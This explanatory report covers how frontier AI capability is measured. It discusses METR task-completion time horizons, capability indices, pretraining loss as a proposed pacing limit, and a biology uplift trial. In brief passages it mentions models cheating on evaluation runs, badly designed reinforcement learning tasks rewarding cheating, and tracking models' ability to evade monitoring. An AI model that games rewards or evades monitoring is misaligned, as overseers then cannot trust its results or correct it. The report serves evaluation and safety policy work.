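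The model then attempts each task, usually six or eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff review suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores. The whole process takes at least a week or two per model.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function from the earlier section on saturation. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. METR picks the h and β that best fit the observed passes and failures, with less weight per task for large families of similar tasks. (It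 uses natural logarithms, which changes the size of β but not the horizons.)

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Since σ(1.386) = 0.8, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that are 1.386/β doublings shorter than h. With an illustrative slope of β = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

80% horizon = 12/2^(1.386/0.6) = 12/2^2.31 ≈ 2.4 hours

At 99% success, the same curve gives a horizon of less than four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The success rate that matters depends on the use. A 50% rate may be enough for a hacker who can try again after every failure, but it isn't enough for a hospital that lets an agent change patient records.

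### What the hours mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chances on each one can vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

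METR measures a task's length by how long it takes testers who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for years would often need much less time.

METR also chose self-contained tasks that a program can score, which rules out a lot of ordinary work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how long a task a model could finish in a virology laboratory.

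### How a scale in hours ran out

METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and, after correcting an error in its analysis, put the model's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the test was nearly saturated and that levels of ability in this range had become very hard to tell apart.

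Opus 4.6 had solved over 80% of the 228 tasks then in METR's suite. Of those 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take over 30 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that length. The successes show that the horizon can't be much shorter than some length, and the failures show that it can't be much longer. Opus 4.6 failed very few tasks, so METR had little evidence of how long its horizon could be.

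The upper bound on a model's horizon rises quickly as the model nears solving all of the longest tasks. Suppose a suite ends with 12 tasks of 16 hours each, and the slope is 0.6. A model that solves six of the 12 has a horizon of 16 hours. Solving eight raises the horizon to 36 hours, and solving ten raises it to 103 hours, so two lucky attempts can nearly triple the estimate. If the model solves all 12, the results fit any horizon above a certain length, including a year.

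In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A regulator with an alert set at 40 hours couldn't have known whether Opus 4.6 had triggered it. The lower bound was still informative, since a model that solves most of the eight-hour tasks can clearly do substantial work. But METR could no longer use the suite to rule out that a model had reached a given level.

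### How much depends on the analysis

With so few long tasks, the estimates also became sensitive to the choice of statistical method. The error METR fixed in March 2026 was a term in the fitting procedure that made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results. The table shows how three changes affected the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6.

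| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The 9-hour figure is the strangest, because METR improved the model's record by deleting its careless failures, and its 50% horizon went down. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so occasional failures on trivial tasks make the best-fitting curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

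Almost all of the difference made by leaving out the public tasks came from a few tasks about optimising AI programs, which Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at. A handful of tasks can therefore move the horizon by 40%. Contamination seems an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

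The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which makes the best models look better than they are. The correction in the table is very uncertain, though, and METR couldn't rule out that the noise made no difference.

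The horizons may also be too short, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. A task that most people fail can therefore look quick if one expert finishes it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failed attempts into account, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

### Is the trend safer than the level?

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time, the time it takes for the best horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the growth rate would stay the same if every horizon were off by the same factor. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress, so an alert set at a horizon of a given number of hours might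 go off four months early or late, which is tolerable if the harm is years away.

The trend is less robust to a change of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available.

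Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

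METR estimates horizons of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so much of the growth between those two models was in the flat stretch, where growth is easiest. This may account for some of the apparent acceleration since 2024. The horizons of 2026 are all well beyond the flat stretch, so it can't explain why they keep growing.

### The price of longer tasks

Adding more long tasks does narrow the uncertainty. The larger suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and had estimated how long the rest would take.

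Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours, or 80 working weeks. This could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. The estimate also assumes that every attempt succeeds, because a failed attempt doesn't give METR a completion time. Based on METR's noise figures, the average of two successful attempts would still be off by more than a factor of about two for a fifth of the tasks.

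Timing people on the tasks costs more as models improve. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, and a suite needs tasks ten times as long to keep the same headroom. The same 100 human attempts would then take 32,000 hours. Each attempt would take eight weeks of full-time work, during which the best horizon would grow by more than 40%. Evaluators can save money by guessing the task lengths instead, but this makes the scale less trustworthy.

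### The November 2026 update

METR published its fix on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite, TH2, includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. METR also introduced a capability index, which the next section covers.

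On the new tasks, horizons were still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra had forecast a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and had given only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. By early March she already thought her forecasts much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so even someone who followed the trend closely had expected slower progress. (The tasks have changed since her forecast, so the comparison is rough.)

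Models did much worse on tasks that needed judgment. When they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, called the more creative tests a welcome change and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

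One likely reason for the difference is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. This is easy to set up when a program can check the answer, as it can for most of METR's older tasks. If training improves checkable work fastest, a horizon based on checkable tasks will overstate what a model can do on other work.

These results matter for Anthropic's threshold for AI research, because a model that replaces researchers has to choose which experiments are worth running. Models still have plenty of room to improve on the judgment tasks. But if no model produces a useful evaluation, the task can't show which model is closest to doing so or how fast models are improving. The scoring also depends on the opinions of METR's staff, who will have to keep the same standards from year to year for the results to be comparable.

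### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

A day after METR's update, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts badly mislead people about AI at work. Using the 80% horizon, he compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs inside the companies. Naam converted scores on a capability index into METR-style horizons and got 26.7 hours for the leading models of early September. He put this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which works out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

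The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and it looks high. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. Opus 4.6's shallower slope of about 0.4 would give less than 4 hours. These figures are still roughly 20 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's own ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when he compares estimates for the same models.

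OpenAI's other figures make its agents look more capable than "12 minutes" suggests. Naam drew on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an 18 November post about coding agents in its own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running finished models).

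If the 12 minutes and the 46% describe the same mix of work, a logistic curve through both points has a slope of about 0.4, close to that of Opus 4.6, and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. A 40-hour horizon is roughly 20 times longer. A large part of the contrast between "a working week" and "12 minutes" therefore arises because the first is measured at 50% success and the second at 80%.

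The same curve helps explain how a system can finish some tasks that would take a person days and still fall below 80% success on tasks longer than 15 minutes. OpenAI announced in September, in its earlier *Research acceleration* post (2026), that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the curve, agents would complete about 20% of tasks that take three eight-hour days.

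#### Replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections from readers. One is that the capability index may be a poor basis for the comparison. This weakens the 26.7-hour figure but doesn't eliminate the gap, because METR's own results also imply one. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) (discussed in a later section). Even if Anthropic is far ahead, that would not explain why OpenAI's own models do so much worse inside OpenAI than on tests.

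The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Some real work requests are impossible for any agent, for example because it lacks access to a file or the idea it has to implement doesn't work. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks are impossible. To reach 80% overall, an agent then has to succeed on 94% of the rest. For the model in the earlier illustration, with a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon drops from 2.4 hours to about 29 minutes, while the 50% horizon drops only from 12 hours to about 8. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon.

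Different ways of timing tasks could explain more of the gap. METR measures how long a task takes a newcomer. If OpenAI measures how long it takes its own researchers, who know the code, then a task that takes them 12 minutes might take one of METR's contractors an hour.

These explanations make METR's results and the companies' figures easier to reconcile, but the charts still don't reliably forecast how much work AI will take over, because someone at a company has to deal with the vague and hopeless requests too. This objection is weaker for dangerous uses. An attacker can choose the tasks that suit the model and ignore the others, so METR's cleaner tasks may be the better guide to the most a model can do.

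Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain this, because when a model's underlying horizon doubles, its 80% horizon doubles too. A constant difference between newcomers and insiders can't explain it either.

Four months is short, though, and the mix of work probably changed in that time. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If researchers give a better agent harder work, its success rate may barely change, much as CASP's median scores can fall when the organisers pick harder proteins. OpenAI could test this by running each new model on a fixed sample of the requests its researchers made in June and having an outsider judge the results.

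## Joining many tests on one scale, and measuring pretraining loss

METR extends its scale of task lengths by adding longer tasks, which cost more each year. A capability index instead uses scores on many benchmarks that other people have built, of different difficulty, to estimate model ability on one scale, so it can outlast any one of them. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text or code before its later training, and it requires no test questions. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI developers use it to agree on limits.

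### One ability, many tests

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts models on a single scale so that people can compare them over time. It builds on the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which the section on saturation used for one test. With many models and many tests, the formula becomes:

scoreᵢⱼ = σ(αⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ))

Each model i has one capability C, and each test j has its own difficulty D and slope α. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Scores on a few of the tests are enough to estimate a model's C.

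Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 4, both with a slope of 1. Model A has a capability of 3 and model B has a capability of 4.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 27% |
| Model B | 98% | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(score/(1 − score)). On the hard test this is about −1 for model A and 0 for model B, so B is one unit ahead. The easy test gives nearly the same gap, but much less reliably. If each test has 400 items, the standard error of the gap is about 0.44 units on the easy test and 0.15 on the hard one. A good fit therefore relies mostly on the hard test to separate these two models, while a plain average of the two percentages would weight both tests equally.

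### Why old and new tests must overlap

If older models took only the easy test and newer models took only the hard one, the formula would fit the data equally well whether the newer models were slightly better than the older ones or vastly better. Adding 10 to the capability of every newer model and to the difficulty of the hard test would leave every predicted score unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty.

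One model that has taken both tests is enough to place them on the same scale. Model A is 3 units above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard one, so the tests are 4 units apart. An older model that scored 73% on the easy test has a capability of 1, so it is 3 units behind model B, even if it never took the hard test.

The link is weak if the shared model is close to the ceiling of the old test. If model A had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, the estimated distance between the tests would grow by about half a unit, and the estimated score of every newer model would rise by the same amount. For a model in the middle of the curve, a two-point difference would change the estimate far less. Evaluators therefore need to run new tests while current models still fail a fair number of the old test's questions, and preferably on many models, since any one model may have unusual strengths.

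Wrong answer keys can also distort the link. For an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects each score p for the guessing rate g and the highest achievable score m:

corrected score = max(0, (p − g)/(m − g))

With no guessing and a ceiling of 96%, a score of 95% becomes 99%, which moves the model from 2.9 units above the test to about 4.6.

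If a model gets everything right on every test in an index, its scores set only a lower bound on its capability, as happened with METR's time horizons. The software may still produce an estimate, but it then depends on the assumptions built into the fit. An index can postpone saturation only as long as people keep adding harder tests.

### What a point means

Epoch AI stretches and shifts its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, matching the ECI. The scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 150 isn't "15% more capable" than one that scores 130. Whether the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 130 to 140 depends on the choice of tests and on whether the S-shaped curve is right.

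With that caution, an index can show trends that outlast any single test. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the first rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, the WeirdML index, showed no acceleration. The three that did mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easy to set up.

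An index doesn't explain why a trend changed, though. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at the ECI company by company. OpenAI's line became about twice as steep in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. METR's recent report on faster progress at Anthropic (covered two sections below) considers help from AI agents as a cause of Anthropic's change. nostalgebraist suggests the cause could instead be the reasoning training that OpenAI had introduced earlier, which would also fit the ECI.

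### Four versions

| Index | Who computes it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Epoch AI | comparing models over time |
| AECI | Anthropic | the same, with Anthropic's internal tests and models added |
| MCI | METR | tracking public models, alongside tests relevant to AI research |
| Progress Index | Artificial Analysis | tracking capability over time on one continuous scale |

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal tests, so the link between them is weak and Anthropic's index is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though both give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130. Outsiders also can't recompute Anthropic's index, because it relies on internal tests. Anthropic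 can use it on a model before release, which is an advantage for early warning.

The METR Capability Index (MCI) comes from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. The tests in the Intelligence Index change with each version, so Artificial Analysis uses its separate Progress Index to follow models over time. METR and Artificial Analysis are independent of the developers they score, so their indices are better candidates for a public score than Anthropic's.

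### What one number hides

Giving each model a single capability score works well if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. Lee describes an exception in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164. Someone worried about what these models can do with code would get the wrong leader from the overall index.

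As with the Intelligence Index, a large improvement in a skill that few tests cover barely raises the overall score. Suppose one of 30 equally weighted tests measures hacking, and a new model improves by 3 units at hacking and at nothing else. Its score on that test could rise from 27% to 88%, but its overall capability score would rise by only about 0.1 units.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by using separate indices for dangerous skills, as Epoch AI did for hacking when it compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. They can also publish the difference between each actual score and the score the general index predicts. A model that does far better at virology than its general ability suggests deserves a closer look. But both remedies need tests of the dangerous skill that models haven't saturated, and models have already saturated many of the biology tests that developers relied on.

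### How pretraining loss works

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, teach it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text after the first stage:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

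N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale:

perplexity = e^L

If a model gives the next four tokens of a program probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.92)/4 ≈ 0.80. Its perplexity is about 2.24, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. Lower loss and lower perplexity are better.

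Unlike most benchmarks, pretraining loss doesn't need difficult questions or an answer key, because the answer is whatever the author wrote next. It also has a floor it can't fall below, since even a perfect programmer couldn't always predict what somebody else will name a variable. Nobody knows where that floor is, so we can't tell how much models can still improve.

### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using loss to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. In his view, most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a lot of data. He also published OpenAI's own losses, although this shows competitors where the company stands.

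OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models from GPT-3.5 onwards, it calculates the measure on internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

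| | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Window where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

A model that solves open problems is ten percentage points better than GPT-3.5 at guessing the next piece of code. Loss is therefore sensitive to large changes in ability but hard to interpret. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the next abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

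*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. An industry standard would specify the limit and the milestone.

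Pretraining loss has an advantage over limits on computing power, because it also falls when developers find better methods. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. A limit based on computing power could have missed much of their improvement.

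### A sharp bend in 2026

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

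The lead time depends on which trend continues. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the faster pace and almost three years at the slower one.

The faster decline in loss may not continue. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the accumulated improvements then arrived together. If so, the faster decline is partly OpenAI catching up, and it should slow once OpenAI has done so. Anthropic's results give this some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

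The measurements are also imperfect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the numbers may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

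### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data, publishes Anthropic's own curve and calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares models with similar losses using Anthropic's index, in figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates:

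| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

(The Claude losses come from Anthropic's own code, so they belong to a different scale from OpenAI's.)

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most, which a regulator would need to know to rule out danger.

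In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated this gap for reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their ECI rose 52% as fast as the best open models' did overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most. It might achieve less, because companies that can't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

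Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. He thinks changes to the training setup could do this at almost no cost, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test that contained a Z.

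A milder version would be harder to spot. If a model gave a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to one correct token in every thousand, its loss would rise by about 0.07, more than the difference between 0.76 and 0.70. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and retraining the model briefly to recover hidden ability. They are less sure about changes made for honest reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, which might also raise the measured loss.

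The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A badly designed training task can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and, according to 凤凰网, evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. oaoage reports that Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary and circumstantial, so this objection is less well supported than the first.

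Larsen and colleagues accept much of the criticism but still favour a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They see its failure to cover later training as a reason to add more limits, since slowing pretraining alone would still give people more time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. They therefore want to limit that research too.

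### Why loss and the indices diverge

OpenAI's loss bends in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's index bends at the same time. This is another puzzle, because both should have turned sharply upwards if better prediction makes models more capable.

METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offered an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working through a problem. A model that uses them better can score higher on benchmarks even if its pretraining loss is almost the same. The ECI and MCI let models write at length, so they also capture this improvement, which pretraining loss misses.

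To see how this could produce a steady index, suppose that in one year better prediction adds 1 point and better use of output tokens adds 9. The next year, they add 7 and 3. The index rises by 10 points in both years, even though loss falls much faster in the second. This fits what Mowshowitz saw in OpenAI's data. Pretraining hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so most progress in those years must have come from later training and reasoning.

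METR presents the explanation as a possibility, in a format that gets less review than its reports. Researchers could test it by giving old and new models the same small limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, an index built from those results should bend in early 2026. If the index doesn't bend, one alternative is that the same fall in loss doesn't always raise the index by the same number of points.

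### Can a private measurement serve as a public score?

The two published curves help outsiders a little. Kaplan says people can compare the curves' shapes but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own code. The curves also include models that neither company has released, which public benchmarks don't cover. But nobody can tell from them which company is ahead. Handwriting recognition researchers had much the same problem before Highleyman mailed out his punched cards.

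Even on the same text, comparing models by the usual measure, loss per token, would be misleading. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.20 for both.

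Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared dataset. It would have to consist of text that no developer had trained on, much as CASP uses unpublished protein structures. The organisers would also need to replace it from time to time, and run some older models on each new version so that results stay comparable. Researchers can already measure the loss of open-weight models without anyone's permission. Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text and other data, and got similar results with all three.

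For closed models, the developer has to cooperate, and its incentives change once the score becomes a limit. A company would like a low loss when it wants to impress investors, but a high one when it is close to an agreed limit. The Rupture Brief notes that the proposal leaves each company scoring itself on its own code, and that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's leaders provides for outside checks. Voluntary publication might still help companies that trust one another to coordinate, but a sceptical rival couldn't use it to verify that everyone is keeping to the limit.

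Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, using an index such as the ECI, along with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the numbers. Once a company releases a model, outsiders can run their own tests to see whether its claimed index score was plausible. They usually can't check its pretraining loss, because companies seldom release the model as it was before its later training. If a company doesn't release a model, outsiders need its help to check either number.

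## Trials with people and the judgment of experts

A capability index and pretraining loss both describe a model working alone. The thresholds for weapons concern what people can do with a model's help, which also depends on the people. An uplift trial measures the effect of that help directly by comparing what people achieve with and without AI. When there is no time for a trial, developers ask experts or their own staff to judge instead.

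### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit a group of people and let chance decide who works with AI and who works without it. Those without AI are the control group. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and the researchers compare the outcomes, ideally using graders who don't know which group each person was in:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Trials assign access to AI at random because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except access to AI. If their results then differ by too much to be luck, AI caused the difference.

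A trial's result is an average for people like its participants, using particular models on particular tasks. It can differ a lot from the model's own test score, because people may fail to get good answers out of the model or fail to recognise bad ones. An average can also hide a large effect on a few talented people, which matters if one successful attacker is enough to cause the harm.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

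In summer 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted the techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use.

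All participants first got four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 of them could use the models and the internet, while 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models were the best available in mid-2025, with their safety filters off: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5. The AI group also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out partway through the trial.

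Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the control group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

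There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks (the core three plus pipetting and measuring RNA). In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers added the analysis afterwards, when the planned one had so little data.

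Benchmarks had suggested a much larger effect. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But novices may not know what to ask, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### What the result says about later models

The trial did not rule out an effect from the models of 2025, and it provides very little evidence about how much a model from late 2026 would help. Newer models make different mistakes, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

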